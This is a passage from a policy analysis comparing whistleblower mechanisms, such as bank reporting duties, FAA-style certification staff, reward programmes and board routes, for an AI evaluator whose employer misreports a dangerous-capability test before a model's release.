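In the evaluator's case, the employer itself is at fault. The duty to file rests on the bank, so under a similar rule for AI developers, the managers who rejected her result would decide whether to report it. The normal deadline would also fall on day 31, well after the release. SB 53 likewise puts the duty to report incidents on the developer, and a false draft report isn't a critical safety incident.

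Penalizing companies for failing to report, but not for reporting too much, also encourages them to report almost anything. American financial institutions file more than four million suspicious-activity reports a year. A fraction of that would overwhelm a small AI office, so the law would have to narrowly define what companies must report.

### Aviation staff who certify for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers such as Boeing employ staff who approve parts of an aircraft's design on the FAA's behalf. These staff are in a similar position to an evaluator whose employer wants to release a model. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the House Transportation Committee investigated the aircraft and cited a 2016 Boeing survey of these staff. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences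 of reporting it.

In December 2020 Congress strengthened the rules for companies that make large aircraft. They now work like this:

1. The FAA approves each person who will certify work on its behalf.
2. That person may contact the FAA directly, and the company may not forbid it.
3. A supervisor who interferes with the work can face a civil fine. Interference includes threats and harassment, and also other duties that conflict with certification.
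4. Certification staff must promptly report interference to an office inside the company, which must investigate and inform the FAA.

The same law extended airline whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

If AI had a system like this, the evaluator could refuse to certify the false result and call the regulator on day 1. The company couldn't release the model until it had corrected the report or persuaded the regulator that she was wrong. This is the strongest design for her case because she wouldn't have to get anyone to act before the release.

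It also needs the most new law. A regulator would need legal power to approve models, standards for approving them and enough experts to supervise the evaluators. Without that supervision, companies would in effect be certifying themselves. An evaluator could also block a sound model by mistake or out of a grudge, so the company would need a quick way to appeal.

Fines for interference may not cover less obvious retaliation. An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. An AI law could require the regulator to review the pay and promotions of certification staff each year.

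### A recipient who can act in ten days

Every design that involves an outside report depends on who receives it. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases doubted that anyone would act on their report. Ganz and Koch want the recipient to have ready access to technical experts and to meet deadlines. They cite EU law, which requires acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. In the evaluator's case, the acknowledgement would arrive on day 8 and the feedback long after the release.

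She could send her report to New York's Attorney General on day 1 through the office's secure portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists the laws the office could enforce before the RAISE Act takes effect, including statutes on data security and hacking. Neither deals with a misreported weapons test, so the office might have no clear power to stop the release even if it understood the warning.

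A government can act before a model is released. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet because of cyber risks (Hashim, 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*). OpenAI hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Hashim supports the intervention but criticises the lack of a defined standard for when a model is safe to release. An office that could order a similar short delay, and that had published standards and a team able to rerun the test, would help the evaluator much more than one that could only impose a fine afterwards.

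LawAI points to railway and road transport laws that direct an agency to set up a process for whistleblowers to report security problems. It prefers an agency with experience handling sensitive AI information. In 2025 it suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

### Trade secrets

With a designated recipient, staff would also not have to guess which outsiders they may talk to. That question was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

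The immunity in the 2016 trade secrets law fits the reward designs fairly well, since both depend on a suspected violation. But the disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate that violation, and a company might argue that someone seeking $3 million was also doing it for the money. An exception for danger to life would need its own immunity if it also covered lawful dangers. A duty to report lawful dangers would need one too, because it would be unfair to require a disclosure and then let the company sue over it. A defence fund's lawyers are covered, but outside technical advisers who aren't lawyers may not be.

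Large rewards could also tempt employees to copy far more than they need, including model weights, which an evaluator has no reason to send. The office could tell employees to send only the test score, the draft and the location of the records, and then get the rest from the company.

### Hazardous information

Her evidence might include instructions for making a pathogen. The board route and the aviation model best limit the risk of a leak, because few people need to see the material and it can stay on the company's systems. Full eligibility is riskier, since a whistleblower who wants to prove her case may send everything she has. A bank-style system would collect thousands of such reports in one place, which would become a target for thieves. Any recipient should accept a short description first and arrange secure access to the dangerous details later.

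Experts disagree about going public. Ganz and Koch helped write Gitau and colleagues' proposal to protect public disclosure, but they advise against it in their own guide because it has no precedent in the United States. The guide's rule is better for a weapons test, at least where a competent office can act quickly. If no such office exists, a public statement that the result is false, without the technical details, may be the only timely warning.

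### False reports

Rewards give people the most reason to invent or exaggerate claims. Under FinCEN's proposed rule, whistleblowers would have to certify that their information was true to the best of their knowledge, and anyone who knowingly lied or misled by omission would lose the award. FinCEN could also bar people from the programme permanently. These rules wouldn't punish honest mistakes, which is right, because an evaluator can misread a test.

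Waiting periods do little to prevent false reports, since a false claim can go undetected for 120 days if nobody checks it. The company would catch more errors if it reran the test during a five-day wait. The protection designs give people less reason to lie but can still attract those who want to delay a dismissal or departure. Mandatory reporting mostly produces reports that are true but trivial, because people fear punishment for leaving something out.

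Evaluators' claims are easier to check than most whistleblower claims, because an office with access to the model could often rerun the disputed test within days. This is true whichever design led the evaluator to report.

### The designs side by side

Until a licensing law exists, the most practical combination for this case would be a route to the board, a government office that can order a short delay, and a waiting period tied to release, with an exception for danger to life. The combination should also explicitly protect employees' equity, because even a generous reward is uncertain and slow.

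The table shows the first day each design lets her report externally without losing the reward, or otherwise starts to help. For the reward designs, we assume an adequate penalty.

| Design | Speed | Incentive | Effect on internal reporting | Legal change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full eligibility | Day 1 | Strong | May weaken it unless the law requires an internal report first | AI reward law |
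| Exclusion with exceptions | Day 121, or day 1 if another exception applies | Weak before release | Encourages it, because the wait usually starts with an internal report | AI reward law; the SEC's rule covers only securities violations |
| 120-day wait | About day 121 | Weak before release | Encourages it only if the wait starts with an internal report | AI reward law |
| Release-linked wait | Day 6 | Strong | Encourages it | AI reward law that defines release |
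| Danger-to-life exception | Day 1 | Strong for grave dangers | Little effect if she must still tell the company | Exception in a reward law, with quick rulings |
| Smaller share for assigned work | Day 1 | About half as strong | Encourages it if a manager's refusal restores the full share | AI reward law that defines assigned work |
| Equity compensation | After retaliation | Cuts her expected loss by about half | Encourages it if the law protects internal reports | A clause in whistleblower law |
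| Interim reinstatement | Weeks or months after dismissal | Moderate | Encourages it if the law protects internal reports | None for covered employees in California; new law for most others |
| Legal defence fund | Day 1 | Modest | Helps staff make clearer reports | None for a private fund |
| Temporary visa relief | After dismissal | Strong for visa holders only | Encourages it among visa holders | Act of Congress |
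| Route to the board | Day 2 | Modest | Strengthens it | None if voluntary |
| Auditor's duty, as in Section 10A | About day 9 | A duty on the outside firm | Strengthens it, because the board hears first | New duty, access rights and a recipient |
| Company's duty, as for banks | Day 31, sooner if urgent | A duty on the company, not on her | Encourages staff to tell compliance | Wider reporting duty and legal immunity |
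| Certification staff, as in aviation | Day 1 | A duty, and power to hold up the release | Strengthens it, because the company needs her approval | Licensing law and an expert regulator |
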